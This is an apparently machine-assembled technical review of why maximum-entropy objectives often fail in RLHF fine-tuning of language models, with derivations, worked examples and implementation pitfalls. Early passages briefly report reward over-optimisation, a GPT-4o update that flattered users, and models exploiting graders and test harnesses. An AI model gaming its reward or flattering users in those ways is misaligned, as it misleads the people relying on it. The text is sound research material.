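# Failure Modes of Maximum-Entropy Objectives in RLHF

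## How reward-based fine-tuning works and why people add an entropy term

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model that has already learned to predict text. It adjusts the model so that its answers score well with a second network that imitates human judgement. A maximum-entropy objective rewards the model for a high score and also for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. The idea comes from robotics and games, where it has worked well. It has worked much less well in language models, where the extra term often doesn't help, and some runs that use it end in noise or in answers that score well but that people would judge to be poor.

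Researchers call the model under training the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives response y to prompt x.

### From demonstrations to a reward

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard pipeline as starting with supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to assign a higher probability to each next token in those answers (a token is a word or a piece of one).

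The next stage builds the scoring network, or reward model. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, r(x, y). To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, most implementations use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

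Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l is the other. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula gives the chosen answer a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the lower-scoring answer, the loss would be 1.31, and training would push the scores towards the opposite order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged.

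In the last stage, the policy writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, part of the reason to go beyond the first stage is that the reward model can steer the policy to good responses that the written demonstrations do not contain.

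The objective in this stage has a brake built in:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β controls the strength of the penalty for diverging. In practice the training code often applies the penalty to each response, replacing the score with r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). With β = 0.05, a response 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.15 from its score. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial, because text becomes less coherent when a policy maximises the reward model's score without it.

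That loss of coherence reflects a more general problem. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy that optimises it hard enough finds answers that score well for the wrong reasons. In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Lambert explains the set-up in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF. Human labels cost too much to collect throughout training, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled the comparisons instead. Smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels, and the policy was trained against a proxy alone. The proxy's score rose throughout, while the gold score peaked and then fell. With a larger proxy, the gold score fell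 later and more gradually.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy also scores well on new prompts, but the score itself is flawed. Lambert gives an example from production. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and rolled it back on 28 April. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down had outweighed the primary rewards, while offline benchmarks and user tests looked good.

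When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, training doesn't need a reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response 1 if it passes the check and, typically, 0 if it fails. This removes the learned approximation of human taste, though Lambert notes that models also exploit graders and test harnesses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that many RLVR implementations switch off the KL penalty, so the policy is no longer penalized for moving away from its starting point.

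### One update, step by step

A policy-gradient method samples a response y to a prompt x and computes its advantage, A, which is the response's score minus the expected score. It then updates the network in proportion to A · ∇ log π(y|x).

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, to which the policy gives probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The policy samples the second, which scores 0.6 above expectation. The network produces its probabilities from raw numbers called logits, one per response, and the gradient of log π for the sampled response is 1 minus its probability on its own logit and minus the probability on each of the others: (−0.5, +0.7, −0.2). Multiplying by the advantage of 0.6, with a step size of 1, changes the logits by (−0.30, +0.42, −0.12). The new probabilities are 0.37, 0.45 and 0.18. One good result has made the second response the favourite. (Real steps are far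 smaller.)

The expectation in this calculation is the baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for RLHF, trains a separate value network to predict it. Two other methods need less compute because they instead sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) sets each response's baseline to the average score of the other responses. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each of the others has 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Leaving the response out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Ahmadian and colleagues found that even plain REINFORCE, the simpler method that RLOO builds on, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They attribute this to pre-trained models already concentrating their probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes updates much less noisy than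 in older reinforcement-learning problems.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its V3 model according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The same four scores have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. GRPO also uses PPO's clipping rule, under which a sampled token contributes no further gradient once an update has moved its probability by more than a set fraction (often 20%) in the direction its advantage favours. GRPO normally puts the KL penalty into the loss as a separate term, whereas RLOO subtracts it from the reward, and an entropy term can go in either place.

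Both methods get no reward signal from a prompt when every response in the group succeeds or every one fails, because all the advantages are zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that in GRPO, the only gradient left in this case comes from the KL term. An entropy term in the loss would also contribute a gradient, with no reward signal to oppose it.

### What entropy measures

At each step the policy has a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The entropy of that step is

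H_t = −Σ p log p

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Suppose a confident model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and nothing to the rest. Its entropy is 0.17 nats. A hesitant model with 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has 1.28 nats. Raising e to these values gives a rough count of live options, about 1.2 for the first model and 3.6 for the second. A uniform distribution over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 11.5 nats, and text sampled from it would be gibberish.

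The entropy of a whole response is measured in two ways, and confusing them leads to badly wrong coefficients. The entropy of the distribution π(y|x) is the expected sum of H_t over the response's tokens, but papers on RLVR mostly report the average per token. For a response of 500 tokens at 0.25 nats each, the sum is 125 nats and the average is 0.25 nats.

An entropy term is any addition to the objective that pays the policy for higher entropy, with a coefficient α. If it replaces the KL penalty, the result is the maximum-entropy objective:

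maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π(·|x))

The ideal solution to the maximum-entropy objective gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)/α) (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025, *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*). When α = 1, the relative odds of any two responses equal their Bradley-Terry preference odds, a property called preference matching.

### The case for paying for entropy

A policy gradient can only reinforce actions that the policy samples. If the best action never comes up, training keeps reinforcing the best of those that did, and the policy converges on it. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, gives the example of a language model that learns to produce the right answer format around wrong answers. An entropy term counters this by shifting probability from the most likely actions to less likely ones, so the policy keeps sampling them.

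Williams and Peng proposed the entropy term in 1991, and it became nearly standard in deep reinforcement learning. A3C (2016), which trains many copies of an agent in parallel, adds an entropy bonus to its loss, and PPO (2017) includes one as an option. Soft actor-critic (2018), a method widely used in robotics, builds entropy into the objective itself. Shen calls the benefit in robotics and games significant.

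Besides encouraging exploration, an entropy term can make optimization easier. Ahmed and colleagues (2019) found that more random policies can make the objective smoother in some environments, so that gradient steps are less likely to stall at a poor local optimum. Shen proves that, for a softmax policy, the gradient of the expected reward is never larger than twice the policy's entropy. A policy with almost no entropy has therefore almost stopped learning, even if its answers are bad. Shen also shows that an entropy term can tighten the bound on how far a nearly converged policy is from the best one, but that it adds a bias that grows with the vocabulary size and the response length. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) argue that entropy also improves robustness, because a policy that has learned several ways to do a task performs better when conditions change.

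For language models, the most pressing reason to add an entropy term is entropy collapse, an early and sharp fall in entropy after which the policy hardly explores. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO. Average entropy per token started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then continued falling to nearly zero.

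The three-response example shows why this happens. The update there rewarded a response with probability 0.3, and entropy rose slightly, from 1.030 to 1.032 nats. If the same advantage had gone to the response with probability 0.5, entropy would have fallen to 0.93 nats. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the general rule that entropy falls when probability and advantage are positively correlated across responses, and rises when they are negatively correlated. In their runs the correlation was mostly positive, since a pre-trained model tends to be right where it is confident, so rewarding correct responses lowered entropy.

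Cui and colleagues also measured what the fall buys. They trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy term, and found that one curve fitted the runs:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

R is the score on validation problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted for each model and dataset. The score reaches its maximum, b − a, at zero entropy. For example, with invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.9, a model scores 0.41 at 0.5 nats, 0.57 at 0.1 nats, and 0.60 at zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in score occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point.

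Along this curve, lower entropy goes with a higher score, so the curve gives no direct reason to expect that raising entropy will help. The argument for an entropy term is that the policy's entropy falls too soon, and that a slower decline might lead to a better curve with a higher ceiling. This hypothesis is about runs other than those used to fit the curve. Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or off-policy data found different patterns.

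Other evidence does suggest that models lose something useful when entropy falls. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and around self-correction and rare solutions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) linked deeper entropy collapse to worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less well. These are correlations, and some results suggest the opposite. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work that improved performance by minimising entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods using a 7-billion-parameter model. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early and still solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test. The best method reached 77.2%, but the methods' ranking by accuracy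 did not match their ranking by entropy.

### The decision

Someone setting up a training run must first decide whether to add an entropy term. Low entropy alone is a weak reason to add one. A better reason would be signs that the policy has stopped finding answers it could still learn from. With a learned reward model, wider exploration also risks turning up more bad answers that score highly.

Çağatan and Akgün add the entropy term to the reward of each response, where the KL penalty usually goes, while Shen adds it to the loss, as do Cui and colleagues. The term's coefficient, α, has no safe default, partly because its effect depends on whether the code sums entropy over tokens or averages it. In tests by Cui and colleagues, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 hardly affected entropy, and 0.01 made it explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady, but the model still did no better than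 the baselines.

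## What policy the maximum-entropy objective asks for

One way to judge a value of α is to work out which policy would do best on the objective if training could run for ever and the network could represent any distribution. Çağatan and Akgün derive this policy in the same way as the known solution for the KL-penalised objective. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − α Σ π(y) log π(y)

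Both sums run over all possible responses, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −α Σ π(y) [log π(y) − r(y)/α]

The term r(y)/α would be a log-probability if exp(r(y)/α) summed to 1 over all responses. It doesn't, but dividing by the total, Z = Σ exp(r(y)/α), gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Substituting r(y)/α = log π*(y) + log Z into the objective leaves

J(π) = α log Z − α KL(π ‖ π*)

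The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only optimum, and any other policy's objective value is lower by α times its KL divergence from π*.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the constant cancels against Z. Doubling every reward has the same effect on π* as halving α, so the effect of a given α depends on the spread of the rewards.

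The same steps applied to the KL-penalised objective give

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The only structural difference is the factor π_ref(y), but it has a large effect. Suppose there are three possible responses, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the last is gibberish. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.3, just under 0.7, and one in a million. With β = 1, the KL-penalised optimum gives them 0.54, 0.46 and about two in ten million. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy optimum gives them 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Gibberish gets 9% because the maximum-entropy formula uses only its score and leaves out what the reference model learned about which text is likely.

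### Entropy as a KL penalty towards noise

Çağatan and Akgün call the maximum-entropy objective reference-free, but it has an implicit reference model. Let u be the uniform distribution over all N possible responses, so that u(y) = 1/N. Then

KL(π ‖ u) = Σ π(y) log(N · π(y)) = log N − H(π)

and therefore H(π) = log N − KL(π ‖ u). Since log N is a constant, rewarding entropy with coefficient α is the same as penalising divergence from u with coefficient α. For responses of a fixed length, u is a model that draws every token at random from the whole vocabulary.

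This changes what a large coefficient does. As β grows, the KL-penalised optimum approaches the reference model, which writes fluent text. As α grows, the maximum-entropy optimum approaches noise. (Keeping a KL penalty alongside the entropy term brings π_ref back into the optimum.)

Shen makes the same point about single tokens. Maximising entropy pulls every token's probability towards 1 divided by the vocabulary size. This gives a neglected good action a useful share of the probability in a game with a handful of actions, but in a language model nearly all the tokens that gain probability are wrong.

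### How much probability the bad tokens get

Take a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens and a single step at which 5 tokens are good and earn a reward of 1. The other 152,059 earn 0. In the optimum each good token has a weight of exp(1/α) and each bad token a weight of 1, so the bad tokens' share of the probability is

152,059 / (152,059 + 5 · exp(1/α))

| α | Share of all bad tokens together | Share of each good token |
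|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006% | 20% |
| 0.08 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.10 | 58% | 8.4% |
| 0.20 | 99.5% | 0.1% |

At α = 0.10, each good token is still about 22,000 times as likely as each bad one, but there are so many bad tokens that together they have more than half of the probability. The two groups have equal probability at α = 1/log(152,059/5), or about 0.097. Having 50 good tokens instead of 5 helps only a little, raising that α to 0.125.

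Under a KL penalty, unlike under the maximum-entropy objective, no value of β can raise the optimal policy's probability of bad tokens above the reference model's. If the reference model puts 50% of its probability on bad tokens, the optimal policy puts 0.0045% on them at β = 0.10 and 27% at β = 1.

The threshold is much lower for whole responses. Let a response have T tokens, with 5 good choices at every step, and let it earn a single reward of 1 at the end if every token was good. There are then 5^T good responses among 152,064^T possible ones, and the half-and-half point is

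α = 1 / (T · log(152,064/5)) ≈ 0.097/T

When responses are 500 tokens long, the good and bad ones have equal total probability at α = 0.00019. This value falls as responses get longer because the maximum entropy grows with every token while the reward stays the same. The transition also becomes much steeper. At this length, setting α 1% above the equal-probability value leaves the good responses with a total probability of about e^−51, and setting it 1% below leaves the bad ones with about e^−52.

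Çağatan and Akgün divide each response's log-probability by its length, partly to stop the policy from raising its entropy bonus just by writing more. In the example, this turns the coefficient into α/T, and the half-and-half point returns to α = 0.097 for every T. The threshold no longer depends on length, but it still exists, as does the sharp change around it. When responses differ in length, the normalised term is no longer an entropy, and the optimum becomes exp(|y| · (r(y) − c)/α − 1), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Greater length then raises a response's probability if its reward is above c and lowers it if its reward is below c.

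The one-token example also makes preference matching less appealing. With α = 1, the odds of a good token against any particular bad one are 2.7 to 1, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires, but the good tokens together have less than 0.01% of the probability. For good responses of 500 tokens to have half the probability without length normalisation, every bad response would have to score about 5,160 points lower.

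### Two bounds on how far a policy falls short

Shen asks how much worse a trained policy can be than the best one, first without an entropy term and then with one.

The first proposition's bound on the gradient, twice the entropy, follows from the softmax. The gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability times its advantage. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the absolute values of these products at one step sum to at most Σ p(1 − p). This can't exceed the entropy, because 1 − p is never larger than −log p. In the earlier example of a confident model with an entropy of 0.17 nats, Σ p(1 − p) is 0.059.

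A small gradient can mean that the policy has succeeded or that it is stuck, and the other half of the proposition distinguishes the two cases. If the gradient's norm is at most ε, the policy's shortfall on a prompt is at most ε/C, where C is the highest probability that the policy gives to an optimal response, divided by the number of training prompts and by the square root of the maximum response length. A policy that gives an optimal response a fair probability is therefore close to optimal once its gradient is small enough. But if the most likely optimal response has a probability of one in a billion, the bound allows almost any shortfall.

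With an entropy term, Shen's second proposition gives

shortfall ≤ ε² / (2αC_α) + α · (T log V − log M)

where V is the vocabulary size, T the maximum response length and M the number of optimal responses. Shen writes the last term as λH · log(|A|/|A*|^(1/H)), with H standing for the horizon, which is the maximum response length and has nothing to do with entropy.

This last term is the bias that the entropy term introduces. No policy can have more entropy than T log V, and a policy that only produces optimal responses can't have more than log M. The difference, multiplied by α, is the most reward that the optimum could lose in exchange for extra entropy. In the worked example M is 5^T, and the bias term reaches 1, the entire reward, at α = 0.097/T, where good and bad responses also have equal total probability. At smaller α the bound is loose. For a single token at α = 0.05, the bound is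 0.52, but the optimum loses only 0.00006.

Shen sees a benefit in the other term, because ε² shrinks faster than ε as training converges. This benefit requires C_α to stay well away from zero, and in a language model it can't. C_α contains the square of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any token, and for a vocabulary of 100,000 that square is at most 10^−10. With α = 0.0005, the gradient's norm would have to fall below 10^−7 before this term dropped below 0.1. The proposition describes the drawback of an entropy term well, but its description of the benefit hardly applies to language models.

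The number of good answers to a real prompt is hard to control, so Shen tested the effect of sparse optima on a synthetic task. The task has one step and 100,000 actions. Either 1, 5, 10 or 15 of them are optimal and earn a reward of 1, another 500 earn 0.2, and the rest earn nothing. To imitate pre-training, Shen started the optimal actions and 500 random others with somewhat higher logits than the rest. Shen chose each method's coefficient by grid search and averaged the results over 20 runs. The entropy term helped with 10 or 15 optimal actions but not with 5 or fewer.

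Shen offers this as a demonstration of the bias, but the coefficients in the test were only 0.0005 to 0.0007. At those values the bias term is below 0.01, and the ideal optimum gives practically all its probability to the optimal actions. A more likely cause is that the policy rarely sampled those actions. With the test's starting values and batches of 64, an average batch has about a 1 in 580 chance of including the optimal action when there is only one, and about a 1 in 39 chance of including at least one when there are 15. Spreading probability over 100,000 actions does very little to increase the chance of sampling a particular one. A version of the entropy term that covers only the more likely actions still helped when the ordinary term did not, and Shen develops it into a method called AEnt.

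### When later entropy distorts an earlier choice

In a task with several steps, the entropy available later also affects which first step the objective favours. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a small decision problem. The agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number leads to a bad one. In either state, the agent then picks a second number. In the good state, the reward is 1 for a number between −0.1 and 0.1, and −20 for anything else. In the bad state, the reward is −1 for every choice.

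The best plan is obviously to go to the good state and choose precisely. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy objective values a state at log ∫ exp(reward), taken over the available choices and multiplied here by a discount of 0.99:

good state: 0.99 · log(0.2 · e¹ + 1.8 · e^−20) = −0.60

bad state: 0.99 · log(2 · e^−1) = −0.30

The bad state has the higher value because the agent can act completely at random there without losing anything more. The exact optimal policy goes there 57% of the time. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the entropy-based method from robotics, went there on almost every attempt because its policy is a single bell curve, which settled over the wrong half of the range. PPO, which Zhang and colleagues ran without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice.

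Text generation has the same structure. In the maximum-entropy optimum, the probability of a first token is proportional to the sum of exp(r/α) over all its possible continuations. A wrong first token whose continuations all fail equally can therefore be more probable than a right one that has only a few good continuations.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that any decision problem with continuous actions can be modified so that the maximum-entropy optimum earns as little as the worst policy in the original problem, without changing the ordinary optimum. They insert an extra state after each step, where some actions continue the original task and the others end it. By adjusting the sizes of the two groups and the reward for ending, they can make the maximum-entropy optimum at that step any distribution they like. The proof doesn't show how common such problems are.

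SAC and PPO were also compared on six more realistic problems, all simulated control tasks. SAC did worse on three that need precise actions: steering a fast vehicle along a track, flying a quadrotor by setting its four rotor speeds separately, and walking a four-legged robot. It did better on balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall, and Hopper, a standard test with a one-legged hopping robot. On the wall task, PPO got stuck in front of the wall, while the entropy term drew SAC towards the wall's ends. SAC also learned to fly the quadrotor under simplified physics and failed only under realistic physics.

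SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence from the vehicle task by training a second value estimate on the same data, without entropy. At one point, when the vehicle was about to leave the track, the usual estimate gave higher values to actions that would let it drift further off. The estimate without entropy gave the highest values to a small range of steering and braking actions that would bring the vehicle back, and PPO had learned the same manoeuvre.

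They then built a variant, AdaEnt, that switches to the entropy-free estimate wherever the two estimates differ greatly. They applied it to SAC and to soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy method. The table gives mean scores with standard deviations. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
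| SAC, α tuned automatically | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC with AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |
| Soft Q-learning | −2,715 ± 453 | −6,083 ± 1,632 | 2,998 ± 158 |
| Soft Q-learning with AdaEnt | −2,078 ± 267 | −4,499 ± 864 | 3,116 ± 25 |

AdaEnt improved both methods on both precision tasks, which supports the explanation. However, the spreads are wide and overlap for SAC on the vehicle task. Tuning a single α for all states improved results on the vehicle task but worsened them on the quadrotor task. None of these experiments used a language model.

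### How far a real run gets

The optimum is the policy that unlimited training would reach. In practice, reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a policy that already writes well and usually stops after a few hundred or a few thousand small updates.

One of Shen's runs shows how far a trained policy can be from the objective's ideal optimum. Shen trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, using GRPO and an ordinary entropy term with α = 0.002, and allowed responses of up to 3,072 tokens. Shen's objective sums entropy over tokens. With five good tokens per step, as in the worked example, the half-and-half point at that length would be about 0.00003. Shen's α was about 60 times higher, so the ideal optimum would be pure noise. Yet the best checkpoint solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, compared with 75.6% for plain GRPO. After about 175 steps, entropy began to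 fluctuate sharply and the scores stopped improving.

The start is slow partly because the entropy term pushes each token's logit in proportion to the token's current probability. Tokens with near-zero probability under the pre-trained model therefore rise very slowly at first.

Varying the learning rate also tests whether the optimum determines the outcome, since a lower rate would then only delay it. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia 1B, a small open model, for about one pass through a summarisation dataset. With a learning rate of 10^−6, the model over-optimised at every entropy coefficient (α) they tried. At 10^−7, training stayed stable, and the model improved on its starting point about as much with α = 0 as with an entropy term. How far the policy moved mattered more than the nominal optimum, though each setting had only one run.

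For someone choosing α, the optimum is most useful for predicting which way the policy will drift. When two responses get the same reward, the entropy term pushes their probabilities towards equality, even if one is gibberish. A KL penalty pushes them back towards their proportions in the reference model. The policy can drift further with more steps or a higher learning rate, so a coefficient that looked harmless over 200 steps may not be safe over 2,000.

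## Putting the entropy term into the training loop

Çağatan and Akgün put the entropy term in the reward by subtracting α log π(y|x) from each sampled response's score before computing advantages. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) put it in the loss in *TRE* by summing the entropy of each next-token distribution. The two versions have different gradients, so an α that works in one may fail in the other.

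### In the reward

The quantity −log π(y|x) is the surprisal of a response. It is large for responses that the policy rarely gives, and its average over the policy's own samples is the entropy. The training code treats it as a fixed number, like the reward model's score, and multiplies it by ∇ log π(y|x). On average this gives the right gradient:

∇H = −E[log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x)]

Differentiating the entropy also produces a second piece, −E[∇ log π(y|x)], but this is always zero because the probabilities sum to 1.

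A common bug is to add α log π(y|x) to the loss and leave the rest to automatic differentiation, which computes only that second piece. Because this piece averages zero, the term adds noise and has no systematic effect on entropy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, describe the same bug in open-source code for KL penalties. In their test with 100 possible actions, the buggy penalty let the divergence rise when it should have fallen. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) likewise found that training was stable with the log-ratio in the reward and unstable with it in the loss. The fix is to multiply log π(y|x) by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant (a stop-gradient). Differentiating ½(log π(y|x))² gives the same gradient.

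A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the reward version credits each token with the entropy of later steps as well as its own. Shen shows that a token's gradient needs only the log-probabilities of that token and the ones after it. The earlier ones average out, so omitting them reduces the noise.

GRPO needs extra care because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four responses are all correct and have surprisals of 100, 110, 120 and 130 nats. With α = 0.0001, their combined scores differ by at most 0.003, but the division turns them into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, which strongly reinforce the least likely response. Almost any other α would give the same advantages. To avoid this, the code can normalise the task rewards first and then add α times each surprisal's difference from the group mean.

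### In the loss

The loss version computes the entropy H_t over the whole vocabulary at each step and differentiates it directly. The loss for a step is the usual policy loss minus α · H_t.

Computing the entropy from the full distribution is much less noisy than estimating it from the sampled token's surprisal. For example, three plausible tokens might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.0299 at one step, with the other 152,061 tokens sharing the remaining 0.0001 equally. The entropy is then 0.39 nats. The surprisal of a single sampled token is 0.11, 2.66 or 3.51 nats for the plausible tokens and 21.1 for a tail token, so its standard deviation is 0.88, more than twice the mean. Over 500 independent such steps, the standard deviation of the summed surprisal is about 20 nats, and in the simplest reward version that sum multiplies every token's gradient.

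The noise is worst when the policy samples a rare token. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the update from one sample. With step size η and advantage A, the logit of a sampled token with probability p rises by ηA(1 − p), and every other token's logit falls by ηA times its own probability. If the advantage is α times the difference between the token's surprisal and the mean surprisal, a tail token's logit rises by about 20.8ηα when it is sampled, and the policy samples a tail token about once in 10,000 draws. The loss version raises every tail token's logit by about 0.000000014ηα at each update. For a single step, the two versions give the same update on average.

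The loss version uses more memory because it needs the logits of the whole vocabulary at every step. For one response of 8,192 tokens, 32-bit logits take up about 5 GB. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hybrid that uses less memory. It puts each sampled token's log-probability, minus its average, into that token's advantage. On average, this has the same gradient as the loss version, and it uses numbers that the policy update has already computed.

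Neither the loss version nor the hybrid counts later entropy. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (Schulman, Chen and Abbeel, 2017) therefore calls the loss version "naive" and the version that counts later entropy "proper". On Atari games, with settings tuned for the naive version, the proper version scored the same or possibly slightly better. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (2022) calls the naive version an entropy cost and the proper version an entropy reward. An entropy cost regularises the current step without favouring actions that lead to more entropy later.

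This changes the policy that training converges to. Setting the loss version's gradient to zero gives each token a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected reward after choosing that token and includes no entropy term. In the earlier two-state problem, the loss version reaches the good state 88% of the time, compared with 43% for the maximum-entropy optimum.

The difference is even larger for long responses. In the earlier 500-token task, the maximum-entropy optimum becomes noise at α = 0.00019, but the loss version still has a fixed point at α = 0.05 where about 95% of responses succeed. Pure noise is also a fixed point, because a policy that never succeeds gets no reward signal to move it away from noise.

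The α of 0.05 in this example is far too high for real training because the example assumes that one bad token ruins the response. Most tokens in a real answer affect the outcome much less. If choosing a good token raises the chance of success by only 0.05, good and bad tokens at that step have equal total probability at α = 0.005. This is close to where entropy became unstable in Cui and colleagues' tests, though the agreement may be a coincidence, since GRPO also rescales the rewards.

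### Sum or average

Every token adds some surprisal, so summing it over the response rewards length. At 0.25 nats per token and α = 0.001, the average bonus is 0.025 for a 100-token response and 0.125 for a 500-token response. The policy can gain the extra 0.1 by padding its answers.

A KL penalty towards the reference model has much less of this problem because each token contributes the difference between two log-probabilities, which is small while the policy stays near the reference. A KL penalty towards the uniform distribution has the opposite problem. It differs from an entropy bonus by a constant log V per token, so the two are equivalent only when response length is fixed. At 0.25 nats of entropy per token, each token is 11.7 nats away from uniform, so with the same α the penalty is 5.8 for the 500-token response and 1.2 for the 100-token response. Schulman and colleagues saw a related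 effect in Atari, where an entropy bonus did better than the matching KL penalty. They suggest the gain may have come from the small constant added at each step, which encourages longer episodes.

Çağatan and Akgün's length normalisation removes the incentive:

r(x, y) − (α/|y|) · log π(y|x)

Both responses in the example now earn 0.00025. But even with normalisation, the policy can still earn more by adding text that is more random than the rest. Appending 100 tokens at 1 nat each to 100 tokens at 0.25 nats each raises the average to 0.625 nats.

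When the entropy term is in the loss, summing it over tokens doesn't reward longer responses, because no token gets credit for the entropy of later tokens. The policy loss and the entropy still need to use the same averaging. If the code sums the policy loss over a 500-token response but averages the entropy, the effective coefficient is α/500.

### Which tokens the term pulls up

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) derives how entropy responds to a small change in one token's logit. The gradient is

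∂H/∂z = −p(log p + H)

It is positive for tokens whose surprisal exceeds the entropy and negative for the others. The table applies it to the three plausible tokens and the tail from above. The last column gives the resulting change in probability per unit of step size, for a small step in which every logit moves independently.

| Token | Probability | Pull on logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
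| First | 0.90 | −0.254 | −0.0354 |
| Second | 0.07 | +0.159 | +0.0262 |
| Third | 0.0299 | +0.093 | +0.0092 |
| Whole tail | 0.0001 | +0.002 | +0.00002 |

The tail gets 0.8% of the upward pull. That is about 80 times its share of the probability, but still very little. It receives even less of the probability that the first token loses, about 0.06%. At this point the entropy term mostly does what its designer wants, which is to move probability from the favourite to the two plausible alternatives. (In a real network the logits share weights, so they don't move independently.)

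The tail's share of the upward pull grows quickly as the tail gains probability. If the plausible tokens keep their proportions, the tail gets 7% of the pull when it holds 0.1% of the probability and 41% when it holds 1%.

The entropy term can push probability into the tail because most of the attainable entropy is there. Three equally likely tokens have an entropy of log 3, or about 1.1 nats, while the whole vocabulary can reach log 152,064, or about 11.9. Once the plausible tokens are equally likely, the policy can gain entropy only by giving probability to the tail. Moving 10% of the probability there, spread evenly, raises the entropy from 1.1 to 2.5 nats.

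An easy mistake is to reuse GRPO's usual KL loss for entropy by making the reference model uniform. This can make the pull on the tail much stronger from the start. The loss uses an estimator with an extra correction term, and Tang and Munos show that differentiating this estimator gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π). In the example, that gradient's total upward pull on the tail is about 1.0, nearly 500 times the entropy term's.

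### Testing the "total tail instability" bound

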